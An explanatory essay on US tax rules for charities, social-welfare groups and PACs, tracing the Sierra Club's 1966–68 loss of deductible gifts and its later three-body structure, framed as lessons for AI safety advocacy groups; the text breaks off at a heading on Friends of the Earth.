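# What AI safety groups can learn from the Sierra Club's 1966 loss of deductible gifts and from other movements

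## How US tax law separates charities, lobbying groups and election committees

US federal tax law gives its largest benefits to charities, and in return it limits their lobbying and forbids them to take sides in elections. A movement that wants to publish research, lobby for a bill and help elect a sympathetic senator therefore tends to use several organizations with separate bank accounts. Environmental groups moved toward this structure after June 1966, when the Internal Revenue Service put the tax deductibility of gifts to the Sierra Club in doubt over its advertisements against dams in the Grand Canyon. Tobacco-control and gun-policy groups later worked under the same rules, as do today's AI safety groups, which want to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm.

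### Exemption and deductibility

A tax-exempt organization pays no income tax on its own revenue. Deductibility is a separate benefit that lets donors subtract their gifts from their taxable income, and most kinds of exempt organization cannot offer it.

A donor who pays 24 percent tax on the top slice of her income might give $1,000 to a charity and deduct the whole gift. The deduction cuts her tax bill by $240, so the gift costs her $760. If she instead gives to an organization that is tax-exempt but cannot receive deductible gifts, the gift costs her the full $1,000. Either organization receives $1,000 and owes no income tax on any interest the money earns.

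An organization that loses deductibility but keeps its tax exemption sees no change in its own tax bill, but it suffers because its donors can no longer deduct their gifts. For a donor who had been deducting at a 24 percent tax rate, the same gift now costs about 32 percent more. If she is willing to end the year $1,000 poorer, she can give $1,000 to this organization or about $1,316 to a charity that still receives deductible gifts.

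US tax law generally restricts lobbying and campaigning more tightly as the tax benefits to an organization and its donors grow, according to the Joint Committee on Taxation's *Present Law and Background Relating to the Federal Tax Treatment* (2022), a briefing by congressional tax staff for a Senate hearing.

### What each organization may do

A charity, called a 501(c)(3) after its section of the tax code, serves charitable, educational, religious or scientific purposes and can receive tax-deductible gifts. A private foundation is a charity that usually gets its money from one source, such as a family or a company, and Congress has put it under stricter rules than other charities. A social-welfare organization, or 501(c)(4), promotes the common good of a community. It is exempt from federal income tax, but its donors get no charitable deduction.

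A political action committee (PAC) raises and spends money on elections under campaign-finance law. A super PAC spends independently of candidates and may accept contributions of any size. The tax code treats both as political organizations under section 527, so they owe tax on their investment income but not on the contributions they receive.

Under these rules, lobbying means trying to influence legislation. It includes talking to a legislator about a bill and grassroots lobbying, which means urging the public to contact legislators about a specific bill. Legislation includes the acts of Congress, state legislatures and local councils, as well as ballot measures and Senate votes on nominees. It does not include the decisions of courts and executive agencies, so a charity can press a regulator for a stricter rule, or sue, without that counting toward its lobbying limit. *Lobbying Issues*,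 by Kindell and Reilly, explains to IRS staff what counts as lobbying. It is a chapter of the agency's *Exempt Organizations Technical Instruction Program for FY 1997* (1996), a training volume without legal authority.

| Organization | Can donors deduct gifts? | What it may do about a bill | What it may do about a candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charity, 501(c)(3) | Yes | Lobby, within limits | Take no side; nonpartisan voter education is allowed |
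| Private foundation, also 501(c)(3) | Yes, on less generous terms | Publish nonpartisan analysis; a penalty tax falls on money spent on lobbying | Take no side |
| Social-welfare organization, 501(c)(4) | No | Lobby without a spending limit | Support or oppose, if campaign work is not its primary activity |
| PAC, section 527 | No | Very little: lobbying on bills generally falls outside its exempt purpose | Raise and spend money to elect or defeat |

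The foundation's penalty starts at 20 percent of what it spent on lobbying, and a foundation that fails to correct the expenditure owes a further 100 percent. In *Practitioner Perspectives on Using § 501(c)(4) Organizations for Charitable Lobbying*, Fei and Gorovitz (2019), lawyers who advise nonprofits, regard this as effectively a ban. The Congressional Research Service's *Lobbying Regulations on Non-Profit Organizations* lists exceptions that include nonpartisan research and "self-defense" lobbying on matters that affect the foundation's own existence or tax status.

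On paper, the ban on candidate work is absolute for charities, and it covers more than endorsements. A charity may not rate candidates, even on neutral professional criteria. In 1988 a federal appeals court held that New York City's bar association had broken the rule by rating candidates for judge. A charity that breaks the rule can lose its charitable status, and it owes a tax of 10 percent of the money it spent on the banned work.

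Religious groups are now challenging this ban in court. In spring 2026 a federal judge refused to approve an agreement under which the IRS would have let churches endorse candidates, according to The Christian Post's *Judge rejects IRS agreement to let pastors endorse political candidates* (2026). By September the Justice Department had told an appeals court that it largely agreed with the religious groups, according to Accounting Today's *DOJ sides with churches in political speech case* (2026). A win for churches would not necessarily help a secular advocacy charity, so it would be unwise for such a charity to plan on one.

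Lobbying can be a social-welfare organization's only activity. About the only condition the exemption itself imposes is that the lobbying serve the organization's exempt purpose. This is the rule people most often get wrong. They think lobbying cannot be the organization's main activity, and the mistake also appears in writing on the Sierra Club. The IRS's *Rev. Rul. 71-530* (1971) concerned a group that recruited tax experts and helped them testify at legislative and administrative hearings. The agency held that the group qualified as a social-welfare organization even though its only activities might involve advocating changes in the law, but that donors could not deduct their gifts.

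The "not primary" limit applies to candidate work, but nobody has settled whether to measure that work by money, staff time or something else. The Joint Committee on Taxation describes how an organization might spend up to half its money on open campaigning and the rest on advocacy about issues that divide the candidates, and still claim to be within the limit. In November 2013 the IRS proposed a list of activities that would count as candidate-related. It received more than 150,000 comments and dropped the draft the following May.

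Social-welfare status has drawbacks besides donors' loss of the deduction. If the organization spends money on campaigns, it owes tax on that amount or on its investment income, whichever is smaller. According to the Congressional Research Service, a 1995 law also bars social-welfare organizations that lobby federal officials directly from receiving federal grants or loans.

### Where the limit on charities came from

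Before 1934, no statute restricted lobbying by charities. A 1919 Treasury regulation provided only that organizations formed to spread "controversial or partisan propaganda" were not educational, and the courts applied it unevenly. They allowed deductions for gifts to the League for Industrial Democracy and the World League Against Alcoholism but denied them for gifts to several temperance organizations and a women voters' league.

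The most important case concerned J. Noah Henry Slee's gifts to the American Birth Control League. Slee was president of the Three-in-One Oil Company, treasurer of the League and the husband of its founder, Margaret Sanger. According to Time magazine, he gave the League $56,141 between 1921 and 1926. He deducted all of it. The tax authorities disallowed the deductions, and he appealed.

In the Second Circuit's *Slee v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue* (1930), Judge Learned Hand accepted that the American Birth Control League's clinic, which advised married women when pregnancy would endanger their health, was charitable regardless of how many people disapproved of it. He also thought that not all lobbying disqualified a charity. A society to prevent cruelty to children needs legal powers to do its work, and a state university constantly asks the legislature for money. Hand reasoned that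 lobbying in such cases is ancillary to the organization's main purpose.

The League ran into trouble because it wanted more than freedom for its own clinic. Its charter did not mention the clinic and stated a general aim of repealing the laws against contraception. Hand wrote of such political controversies that "the Treasury stands aside from them." He also rejected the argument that persuading the public is a form of education, because he thought a society for a bigger navy would then qualify as well.

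The first important American ruling on charity lobbying decided only whether Slee, a donor, could deduct his gifts to the League. Fei and Gorovitz make the common mistake of writing that the court denied the League its tax exemption, which was not at issue.

Congress wrote a limit on charities' lobbying into the statute with the Revenue Act of 1934, which required that "no substantial part" of a charity's activities be "carrying on propaganda, or otherwise attempting, to influence legislation." This rule, known as the substantial-part test, has little legislative history. The Senate Finance Committee's staff drafted it, and its apparent sponsor, Senator David Reed of Pennsylvania, complained about the wording on the Senate floor. He had wanted to deny deductions for gifts that served the giver's own interests, and he named the National Economy League, a group that campaigned to cut federal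 spending. He said of the drafters, "I think we gave them an impossible task," and admitted that the wording went much further than the committee intended.

Kindell and Reilly add context that suggests Reed was acting partly in his own interest. The National Economy League wanted to cut veterans' benefits and had been attacking Reed's plan while he ran for renomination as a defender of veterans. The League lost its charitable ruling within three months after the new rule took effect. Kindell and Reilly suspect that most of Congress simply felt charities should lobby less and used the opportunity Reed gave them.

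The 1934 rule and *Slee* can give opposite answers, although people often treat the rule as *Slee* in statutory form. Hand considered the purpose of the lobbying, while the statute limits its amount. Under the statute, the Birth Control League could have kept its donors' deductions while campaigning for general repeal, provided the campaign was a small part of its work. The society to prevent cruelty to children, whose lobbying Hand thought harmless, could lose its charitable status by lobbying too much. The limit applies even when the motives are good. In 1967 the IRS ruled that a group substantially engaged in promoting laws to protect animals was not a charity, even if those laws might benefit the community.

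### Why "substantial" gave no safe line

Congress did not set a numerical limit for "substantial" political activity. The 5% figure that lawyers have quoted since 1955 comes from the Sixth Circuit's decision that year in *Seasongood v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue*, another case about a donor's deduction. Murray Seasongood, a former mayor of Cincinnati, gave money to the Hamilton County Good Government League, which ran a radio forum, told voters when to register and distributed literature on rat control. It also supported and opposed bills and endorsed candidates. Congress did not ban candidate work by charities until 1954, after the tax years at issue (1946 to 1949). Seasongood testified that the political work took "something less than 5%" of the League's time and effort. The court found that this was not substantial and allowed his deductions.

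That is weak support for a national rule of thumb. Seasongood was the only witness, he had been the League's president for eleven years, and nobody challenged his estimate. The League spent $2,534.90 in 1948, but volunteers did nearly all of the political work, so measuring that work by spending would have shown almost none. The court never held that 6 percent would be too much. It also defined influencing legislation narrowly, looking for direct appeals to lawmakers, and IRS regulations have since included appeals to the public.

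The Tenth Circuit refused to use a percentage test in *Christian Echoes National Ministry, Inc. v. United States of America* (1972). Christian Echoes was the anti-communist ministry of Billy James Hargis, an Oklahoma preacher who took in roughly $677,000 to $1 million a year in the early and middle 1960s. His magazine and broadcasts urged followers to write to Congress for school prayer and against foreign aid, to abolish the income tax and to get the country out of the United Nations. Hargis believed his tax exemption was safe because he never lobbied in Washington and never supported a particular bill. The trial court agreed and counted only one attempt to influence legislation, on the school-prayer amendment.

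The appeals court held that the ministry's appeals to the public were attempts to influence legislation, even where Hargis named no bill. It said that whether these attempts were substantial depended on the organization's objectives and circumstances, and that a percentage test "obscures the complexity" of balancing them. The court did not estimate what share of the ministry's work was lobbying, but it found the lobbying "substantial and continuous" and pointed to hundreds of exhibits. The ministry had also attacked and supported candidates, which was a separate ground for losing its tax-exempt status. The IRS agents who re-examined the ministry had recommended no change, but the national office overruled them.

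Even a charity that wanted to track its own lobbying had to guess which activities counted. In a 1960 ruling on the League of Women Voters, the Court of Claims included the time members spent studying an issue and agreeing on a position before anyone approached a legislator. If a charity's staff spent 4 percent of their hours talking to legislators and another 20 percent on research for those conversations, a court that included the research would put its lobbying at 24 percent, while a court that didn't would put it at 4 percent.

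Later rulings narrowed the gap a little. In *Haswell v. United States* (1974), the Court of Claims treated spending 16.6 to 20.5 percent on lobbying as strong evidence that lobbying was a substantial part of a group's activities, but said the percentage did not decide the matter. The next year, IRS lawyers advised against using any percentage of spending as the test, because volunteer time, publicity and persistence also mattered. They considered 10 percent too high a threshold even for triggering a closer audit. A charity that spent less than 5 percent on lobbying was therefore probably safe and one that spent more than 16 percent was probably in trouble, but a charity between those levels could not know whether it was within the limit.

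That uncertainty was risky because a charity that crossed the line lost its 501(c)(3) status and its donors' deductions, even if the excess was small. Fei and Gorovitz report that the vagueness still has a severe chilling effect on their clients, and a cautious board would understandably stay well short of a line that nobody could define. Since 1976 most charities have been able to choose dollar limits on lobbying instead, but in 1966 they had neither that option nor the decisions in *Christian Echoes* and *Haswell*. A charity deciding how hard to fight a bill had the 1934 wording, Seasongood's estimate of his own league's work, and a ruling that the hours it spent deciding its position might count against it.

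## How the Sierra Club lost deductible gifts, 1966–1968

In 1966, the Sierra Club publicly fought a bill in Congress to build two hydroelectric dams in the Grand Canyon. The club was a charity, founded in 1892, that ran wilderness trips, published books of nature photography and campaigned for national parks. The IRS questioned its tax status on June 10, 1966, the day after the club advertised against the dams, and did not issue a final ruling until August 20, 1968. For those 26 months, donors could not know whether their gifts to the club were deductible.

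### A foundation in reserve

In 1960 the club's leaders set up a second charity, the Sierra Club Foundation, in case lobbying cost the club its deductible gifts. The Capital Research Center, a conservative group that studies nonprofits, quotes this account from Michael Cohen's history of the club in *IRS revokes Sierra Club's (c)(3) status in 1966*. The Foundation could not take over the club's lobbying, because the 1934 limit applied to it too. But donors could deduct gifts to it for educational work, which let the club spend more of its own money on fighting bills.

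The arrangement was in use by early 1967. For a wilderness conference in San Francisco that April, the Sierra Club (1967) invited registrants to add a contribution toward the costs. It promised to forward the money to the Foundation, which made the gift deductible. Donors wrote the club one check for the whole amount, which a cautious lawyer would have considered too loose.

### The advertisement of June 9

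Representative Morris Udall of Arizona had introduced the dam bill with 36 colleagues from Arizona and California. The Johnson administration backed it, and Udall's brother Stewart was Secretary of the Interior. The bill's main purpose was to bring Colorado River water to central Arizona. The dams would generate electricity, which the government would sell to help pay for the project, but they would not divert any of the water.

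The Sierra Club (1966) argued against the dams in the July–August issue of its magazine, the *Sierra Club Bulletin*. The reservoirs would cover 133 miles of river, 13 of them inside Grand Canyon National Park. The club also thought the dams were a poor investment. It cited the head of the Bureau of Reclamation, the agency that wanted to build them, who had testified that the water project could pay for itself without either dam and end with a surplus of about $100 million.

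On June 9, 1966, the club took a full page in The New York Times and The Washington Post under the headline "Now Only You Can Save Grand Canyon From Being Flooded—For Profit." The page included coupons for readers to send to the President, the Secretary of the Interior, the chairman of the House Interior Committee and their own senators and representatives. The Wall Street Journal counted two ads, and the club itself used the plural in 1966, but its May 1969 *Bulletin* described a single full-page ad that ran in both newspapers (Sierra Club 1969). The earlier accounts therefore seem to have counted the same ad once for each newspaper.

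The coupons made the page hard to defend as public education alone. Giving readers a coupon to send to a senator while a bill is pending is one of the plainest forms of grassroots lobbying, whereas an article about silt and electricity prices might leave them to draw their own conclusions.

Udall attacked the ads in the House the same day, calling them a "flagrant hatchet job." Within 24 hours of publication, the IRS's San Francisco office had a letter hand-delivered to the club's headquarters, warning that the agency might rule donations to the club non-deductible from that date.

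### A penalty before any finding

The letter did not revoke anything. It did most of its harm by making gifts risky while the agency investigated.

In earlier cases, the IRS had investigated complaints before ruling, and gifts received in the meantime stayed deductible whatever the outcome. Alan Otten of The Wall Street Journal described that practice in a July 1966 column, which the club reprinted. This time the agency reserved the right to deny deductions retroactively to June 10. The club called this unprecedented, and The New York Times compared it in an editorial to "inflicting punishment before guilt is established."

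In the autumn of 1966, a donor who paid 24 percent tax on the top slice of her income might have been thinking of giving $10,000 to the Sierra Club. If she deducted the gift, she risked a bill for $2,400 in back taxes a couple of years later. She could avoid that risk by giving to another conservation charity instead. She had to choose before anyone knew how the club's case would end, so the club could lose her gift even if it later won.

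At the same tax rate, a member who deducted the $9 annual dues risked only $2.16. The threat therefore mostly discouraged large gifts, and it did so from the first day. The club could not stop this by appealing, because for the first six months there was no finding to appeal.

In November 1966 the Sierra Club (1966) was still telling applicants on its membership form that their dues and contributions were deductible. The IRS had not yet ruled otherwise, but anyone who relied on the form risked having the deduction disallowed. By October 1968 the club had removed the statement.

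### Who prompted the IRS?

The club believed that a supporter of the dams had prompted the IRS to act against it. The July–August *Bulletin* carried a report that "a leading Congressional advocate" of the dams had contacted a Treasury official immediately after the ads appeared. The club admitted in the same sentence that such reports were "unverified and probably unverifiable," and it did not name the congressman. But on the facing page it mocked Udall's speech and joked that somebody had drafted the IRS into the crusade against "posy-pickers," so readers could easily guess that it suspected him.

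The timing was odd. The IRS had a reputation for moving slowly, and the club's vice president, Edgar Wayburn, joked that the government had never acted so fast except in national emergencies. The administration also backed the bill, and Otten reported that people wondered whether the agency would have moved as quickly against ads that supported the administration.

Sheldon Cohen, the Commissioner of Internal Revenue, replied that the law gave the IRS no alternative and that the club's stand on the dams had played no part. He said the agency would try to move faster in all cases from then on. Cohen was defending his own conduct, and his denial would be more convincing if he had pointed to other groups treated the same way, but according to the Times, the Sierra Club was the first.

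The speed is still weak evidence of a political order, because an IRS official could have acted after seeing the full-page ads in The New York Times and The Washington Post. Even if a congressman did call the Treasury, the call might have started the inquiry without deciding its result. By January 1967 the club was calling the decision "politically motivated," but it had published nothing firmer than the rumor it printed the previous summer. It remains unproven that the call took place or that it caused the letter.

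### The December finding and the club's defense

The IRS sent the club a tentative ruling in December 1966. In the 23-page letter, the IRS charged the club with substantial legislative activity on the dams and the redwoods, according to *Dam Battle* (2017), a digest of that month's press coverage by a participant in the campaign. The club was supporting a bill for a national park at Redwood Creek, in northern California, while the administration preferred a site at Mill Creek. Both campaigns thus opposed administration proposals, but they were also two of the club's biggest, so an impartial investigator would have started with them too.

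The club's best-known defense was that the June ads had cost less than 1 percent of its 1966 budget. It also argued from the wording of the statute, under which the test is whether lobbying is a substantial *part* of a charity's activities. Applying that test means comparing lobbying with everything else the charity does. The club said the IRS had listed a number of lobbying efforts and declared them substantial without making any comparison.

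The club also objected that, under the rule, it could safely argue for an undammed canyon only until a bill appeared. It would then have had to go quiet, just as the danger became immediate.

The 1 percent figure understates the club's lobbying because it covers only the price of the ads, not staff time, testimony or appeals to members. The July–August *Bulletin* cited the dam bill by number and ran several pages of argument against it. When House hearings on new dam bills opened in March 1967, five club representatives appeared, including David Brower, the executive director. That month the Sierra Club (1967) told members that "a sustained letter writing campaign" could convince Congress.

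What to count in the club's budget is also open to argument. In 1965, the last full year before the dispute, book sales and trip fees brought in about two-thirds of the club's $1.48 million in revenue. These activities were meant to pay most of their own costs. If an examiner compared lobbying only with the club's other work, lobbying's share would be much higher. The club could reasonably answer that books about threatened places were part of its educational mission and belonged in the total. No statute or court had specified which calculation to use.

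The club would probably have lost on the law. The court in *Christian Echoes* later counted even public appeals that named no bill as lobbying, and the club's coupons targeted a pending bill. Its complaint about procedure was stronger. The IRS could not define the offense, and it began imposing the penalty before deciding whether the club had committed the offense.

### The final ruling and the move to 501(c)(4) status

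The club appealed within the agency, and the IRS made its final decision on August 20, 1968, when it denied the appeal. The deductibility of gifts had been in doubt since June 10, 1966. Some writers date the loss to that year, and the club itself used the word "revocation" in January 1967, when it was still appealing. But the notes to its 1967 accounts, published in August 1968 (Sierra Club, 1968), describe only a proposal to revoke the status with effect from June 1966. In the same issue, the treasurer complained that the agency had "yet to decide."

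When the directors met in mid-September, Gary Torre, one of the club's lawyers, told them that the IRS had gone a long way toward accepting the club as a 501(c)(4) social-welfare organization. He said that applying for that status would not prevent the club from fighting for its old one (Sierra Club, 1968). The directors decided to apply. A charity that loses its status through excessive lobbying can no longer become a 501(c)(4), because Congress barred the switch in 1976.

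The club would thus remain exempt from tax on its own income, and the ruling did not affect the Foundation. The club would also no longer have to worry about whether its lobbying was "substantial." It had ended up by accident with a lobbying organization alongside a charity that could take deductible gifts, a structure other groups would later adopt. By May 1969 it had also set up a Sierra Club Land Trust to receive deductible gifts of money and property for preserving scenic land.

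The directors did not think this was a good bargain, and over the following months they tried three ways to recover the old status. They planned to support a donor who would sue over a denied deduction, as Slee and Seasongood had done. Senator Lee Metcalf of Montana introduced a private bill that would have let the club keep its status until a court ruled. The directors also tried to get the law changed for everyone.

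In March 1969, Michael McCloskey, the club's acting executive director, urged the House Ways and Means Committee to change the law. He pointed out that since 1962 businesses had been able to deduct the cost of lobbying legislators directly. A power company could deduct what it spent on lobbying for a dam, while citizens who paid a group to oppose the dam might get no deduction. He also found it strange that deductible gifts could pay for attempts to influence agencies and courts but not Congress.

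McCloskey wanted any reform to cover appeals to the public as well as direct lobbying. He argued that if a group could present its facts to legislators but could not ask voters to write in, legislators would have no idea how much the public cared. The club never got its charitable status back.

### Large gifts and small ones

The club's officers agreed that they had lost large gifts. In December 1966 Brower told the San Francisco Examiner that the IRS had cut off major donations and put the club in "financial purgatory," with a loss of perhaps 10 percent of its annual operating income. The club's revenue was about $1.5 million in 1965 and $2.3 million in 1967, so a 10 percent loss would be roughly $150,000 to $230,000 a year. In May 1968 the club's president told its 63,000 members that the decision "has cost us dearly in large contributions" (Sierra Club, 1968). Brower's figure is uncertain,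 since he qualified it with "perhaps" and nobody published a list of the missing gifts.

According to Cohen's history, large gifts and bequests stopped while a "flood of smaller contributions" came in. The club's accounts fit this fairly well. They list $252,522 in contributions for 1967. The 1965 accounts have no separate line for gifts, and the only obvious place for them is a miscellaneous line of $180,796. If the gifts were there, contributions rose by at least about 40 percent from 1965 to 1967, even with major donors staying away. However, the accounts do not sort gifts by size, and they cannot show how much more the club would have received if donors had still been sure their gifts were deductible.

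The effect on the club's overall finances is harder to isolate. Its total funds rose from $496,664 at the end of 1965 to $562,740 at the end of 1966, the year of the letter. They fell to $495,572 in 1967, when the club ran a deficit of $65,551. The deficit would have been $44,000 larger without a change in how the club accounted for printing costs. The treasurer, William Siri, blamed about $63,000 of the deficit on rising costs and late books. The IRS therefore did not cause the 1967 deficit, although the missing gifts would have more than covered it if Brower's estimate was anywhere near right.

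New members could replace some of this money. Income from dues and admission fees rose from $287,193 in 1965 to $477,712 in 1967. But the club needed more than 1,100 members' annual dues of $9 to match one $10,000 gift, and it had to spend a good part of those dues on serving the members. Of each $9, $3 paid for the *Bulletin*, and Siri warned that rising costs were narrowing the margin left for conservation.

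By September 1968 a club committee was reporting that the club urgently needed new funds to keep up its conservation work. The committee recommended higher dues and a "crash" fund-raising program, and the club began billing members three months early to ease its cash shortage. The IRS was only part of the problem. The committee blamed the club's administrative difficulties on rapid growth and asked for better financial control.

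In spring 1969 the members approved a $3 increase in dues by 33,989 votes to 8,116. With about 77,500 members, the club could raise at most about $230,000 a year from the increase, close to the top of the range implied by Brower's estimate. In effect, the club asked its ordinary members to replace the large donors' money. Brower lost an election for a board seat that spring and resigned as executive director in May.

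### Did the IRS action backfire?

By the summer of 1966, the club was claiming that the attack had backfired. The *Bulletin* reported that it had "produced a torrent of favorable publicity" and that millions of people had learned about the dams for the first time as a result. The club did get favorable publicity: the Times defended it, The Wall Street Journal questioned the agency's motives, and a Los Angeles television commentator devoted broadcasts on two days to the affair. A complicated argument about water and power had become a story about the government punishing people who wanted to save the Grand Canyon.

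The Arizona Republic approved of the IRS's action in a December editorial and hoped it would discourage other groups from doing what the club had done. The television commentator had warned of this effect on the National Audubon Society, The Wilderness Society and others. A penalty can bring its target sympathy and still make other organizations more careful, so the club's own fortunes are not enough to show whether the action backfired on the government.

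People who say it backfired often point to the growth in the club's membership, which was spectacular. But it had started before the dispute.

| Date | Members | Yearly growth rate since the previous figure |
|---|---|---|
| End of 1964 | 26,509 | |
| End of 1965 | 34,479 | 30% |
| May 1967 | 50,543 | about 33% |
| May 1968 | 63,000 | 25% |
| May 1969 | more than 77,500 | about 23% |

The club grew by 30 percent in 1965, before the IRS acted against it. It grew at only a slightly faster rate over the next 16 months, which included the ads, the letter and the December finding, and then more slowly. An organization that grows at a steady percentage adds more people every year, even without any action by the tax authorities. The club added about 8,000 members in 1965, roughly 12,000 a year between then and May 1967, and more than 14,000 in the year to May 1969.

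A monthly membership count for 1966 would be a better test of the publicity's effect, because a jump in June or July would be hard to explain any other way. The nearest substitute is a television commentator's remark in June 1966 that the club had 40,000 members. If he was right, the club had already gained more than 5,000 members that year, before the publicity could have had much effect. But he was probably rounding, and an error of a couple of thousand would be large compared with that gain.

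Even a clear jump in membership would not separate the effect of the IRS letter from that of the advertisement that provoked it, because the same readers saw both within days. The club was also becoming better known for its books and the redwood campaign. The letter very probably brought in some members, but the figures do not show that it caused the club's growth. They also give no reason to think that another group would gain members by losing its deductible gifts. The Sierra Club had tens of thousands of dues-paying members and was defending the Grand Canyon, so the same letter would have done more harm to an organization that depended on a few large gifts.

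### What happened to the dams

The club did not become more cautious after the letter. In December 1966 its directors authorized legal action to stop the dams, including intervention before the Federal Power Commission, which could license dams in the canyon even if Congress did not authorize any. By then the project's supporters were looking for a compromise with only one dam, which Brower described as "one bullet in the head instead of two."

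The first bill had already failed. The House Interior Committee approved it in 1966, but by August it clearly would not reach the House floor. In February 1967 the administration dropped both dams from its plan and proposed to pump the water with electricity bought from a group of utilities. Congress could still restore the dams, and several members introduced bills to do so. The House Interior Committee chairman's bill would have abolished Grand Canyon National Monument, which stood in the way of a reservoir.

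The club's campaign clearly mattered, but so did other things. Officials in the Northwest feared that the project would lead to water being diverted from the Columbia River, and some observers thought their opposition had done as much as the conservationists to stop the 1966 bill. Arizona and California politicians blamed each other for its failure. The club's witnesses also had a strong economic argument, since other power plants could produce electricity more cheaply than the dams. Secretary Udall denied that the administration's change of plan was a victory for conservationists. With so many other factors involved, it is impossible to measure how much public anger at the IRS contributed.

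Around the start of October 1968, President Johnson signed the Central Arizona Project into law with no dams in the Grand Canyon, as the Sierra Club (1968) told its members in November. The IRS had rejected the club's appeal about six weeks earlier.

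## Dividing work among separate organizations: environmental groups after 1966

After the Sierra Club lost its deductible gifts, an environmental group could no longer expect to receive such gifts and lobby Congress freely through the same organization. It could stay a charity and rely mainly on research, publicity and lawsuits. It could become a social-welfare organization and lobby as much as it liked, but without deductible gifts. Or it could set up one organization of each kind, perhaps with another for elections, and have to keep them separate.

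A separate lobbying arm protects a charity only if the charity leaves the lobbying to it. Goldsmith's *The IRS Man Cometh*, a law review article on charities that sue, notes that the Sierra Club already had a lobbying arm with social-welfare status, Trustees for Conservation, before the ruling. The club also had its Foundation. But it ran the Grand Canyon advertisements in its own name, and the IRS went after the club's own status.

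### What charity status was worth

Goetz and Brady, in *Environmental Policy Formation and the Tax Treatment of Citizen Interest Groups*, estimated in 1975 how much environmental groups gained from being charities. For a donor with a 25 percent tax rate, losing the deduction raises the price of giving by a third. The effect on gifts depends on how strongly donors respond to price, which economists call elasticity (E). With t as the tax rate, the formula is:

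Percentage change in gifts = 100 × E × t / (1 − t)

With an elasticity of 1 and a tax rate of 25 percent, the formula gives a 33 percent drop in gifts. Goetz and Brady concluded that a third or more of personal gifts to environmental groups depended on charity status. That is probably a little high, because the formula is a straight-line approximation and the price change is large. If elasticity stays at 1 as the price rises, gifts fall by 25 percent. At 1.19, the lowest estimate they cite for nonreligious charities, gifts fall by about 29 percent. Donors with higher incomes would cut back further, since their price of giving rises more, and environmental groups had many such donors.

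Deductibility mattered most to national groups, because a donor who cared about wilderness could easily switch to a similar group that offered the deduction, whereas a local group fighting one landfill had no such rival. Charities could also send bulk mail at about a third of the ordinary rate, which helped groups that recruited by mail. A small local group run by volunteers gained little from either benefit, so it gave up little by lobbying freely.

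### A project in the Sierra Club's three bodies

After the final ruling in 1968, the Sierra Club Foundation became the club's fiscal sponsor. A fiscal sponsor is a charity that receives deductible gifts and pays for another group's charitable projects while keeping control of the money. By 1984 the club also had a PAC. That year the club asked the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces campaign-finance law, about the PAC buying goods and services from the club. One commissioner dissented from the FEC's answer, *AO 1984-24* (1984).

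The club's Beyond Coal campaign, which aims to close coal-fired power plants, is one sponsored project. According to the Sierra Club Foundation's *History*, it began in response to meetings between the Bush administration and coal executives in 2002 and became a national campaign under the Foundation's sponsorship in 2007.

A donor who wants to deduct a gift to such a campaign gives it to the Foundation, although the fundraiser who asks for it may well work for the club. The club raises money for the Foundation under contract and bills it monthly. The Foundation paid $10.85 million for this service in 2023, according to its *Financial Statements*.

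The Foundation's board approves a program in advance, the club's staff do the work, and the Foundation reimburses the charitable costs. The Sierra Club Foundation's *Fiscal Sponsorship*, a page explaining the arrangement to donors, stresses that the Foundation keeps the right to choose other recipients within the purpose of the gift. The donor's money therefore does not belong to the club until the Foundation grants it.

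Club staff could use that money to publish a study of a plant's pollution or to argue before a state utility regulator, since tax law does not count an appeal to a regulator as lobbying. If a legislator introduced a bill to close the plant, the club could campaign for it with dues and non-deductible gifts. The Foundation could also pay for some of the lobbying, but only within the dollar limits that charities have been able to opt into since 1976.

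The club cannot use the Foundation's money to try to defeat a senator who supports the plant. The Sierra Club (2021) sets out the rules in a compliance manual for its staff and volunteers.

| Body | Whom it may ask for money | What the money may pay for | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sierra Club Foundation, a charity | Anyone; gifts are deductible | Charitable work and limited lobbying; nothing for or against candidates | The Foundation's independent board |
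| Sierra Club, a social-welfare organization | Anyone; gifts are not deductible | Lobbying, the running costs of the political program, and messages to members about endorsed candidates | The club's board |
| Sierra Club Political Committee, a PAC | Club members only, up to $5,000 each a year | Campaigning, and up to $5,000 per federal candidate per election | A political team of club staff and volunteers |
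| Sierra Club Independent Action, a super PAC | Anyone, including companies and unions, without limit | Campaigning independent of the candidates | The same political team |

If the club lends a staff member to a candidate's campaign, the PAC must pay the club for her time in advance. Volunteers may help a campaign for free.

Very little of the money goes to elections. The PAC took in $452,883 and spent $679,059 in the two years to the end of 2024, according to ProPublica's *Sierra Club Political Committee*. It gave $425,178 to the club's super PAC, according to ProPublica's *PAC Contributions to Sierra Club Independent Action in the 2024 cycle*. By contrast, the Foundation granted the club and its chapters $95.9 million in 2023 alone. The PAC's figures leave out what the club spends on messages to its own members, but the gap is still very large.

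### What the three-body arrangement costs

The historian Michael Cohen, whom the Capital Research Center quotes, wrote that the club would have to depend on "grass-roots financial support" while its Foundation received the large bequests. The club still depends on grass-roots support for unlimited lobbying, but it now gets most of its money from the Foundation, a charity whose grants come with limits on their use, and from other large sources. In 2023, the Foundation's grants equaled about half of the club's $195.3 million revenue, while annual dues brought in 9 percent, according to the Sierra Club's *Consolidated Financial Statements* (2025).

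The second organization is fairly cheap to run. The Foundation spent $2.6 million on administration in 2023, under 3 percent of what it gave away. It rents its office from the club, and the two share software, so someone has to calculate how much of the use was charitable. The club paid the Foundation $1.1 million that year for the non-charitable use.

It is harder to judge whether the Foundation controls its own grants. Its board can legally refuse the club or support someone else, yet about 98 percent of its grants in 2023 went to the club and its chapters. A critic could say the board is only formally independent. The Foundation would answer that it exists to support the club's charitable work, and that the law requires it to control the spending but not to fund a variety of recipients.

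Goetz and Brady's more basic objection was that money is interchangeable. Suppose the club planned to spend $1 million of its dues on public education about coal. If the Foundation pays for the education instead, the club has another $1 million for lobbying. Deductible gifts have then made more lobbying possible without directly paying for any of it. The law allows this as long as the Foundation's own money goes to permitted work. Karen Paget, in an essay on nonprofit advocacy, called the Sierra Club "an organizational complex" and observed that such groups satisfy the IRS if they have a competent lawyer.

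The heaviest burden falls on the staff, who have to keep a charitable campaign separate from an election that may decide its outcome. In *501(c)(3) Work in an Election Year* (2020), the Sierra Club told employees never to give a candidate a presentation on a campaign funded by charitable money. They could not ask candidates for pledges, mention "November 2020" in public remarks or choose to work in a state because it was a battleground. When they chose a place, they also had to record their nonpartisan reasons.

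If a campaign plan included an election strategy, the club could not use charitable money for any related work. A coal campaigner might have good reasons to work in Pennsylvania in an election year, such as the number of coal plants there, but she could lose her charitable funding for that work if a single memo also mentioned the state's swing voters.

### Friends of the Earth and the League of Conservation Voters

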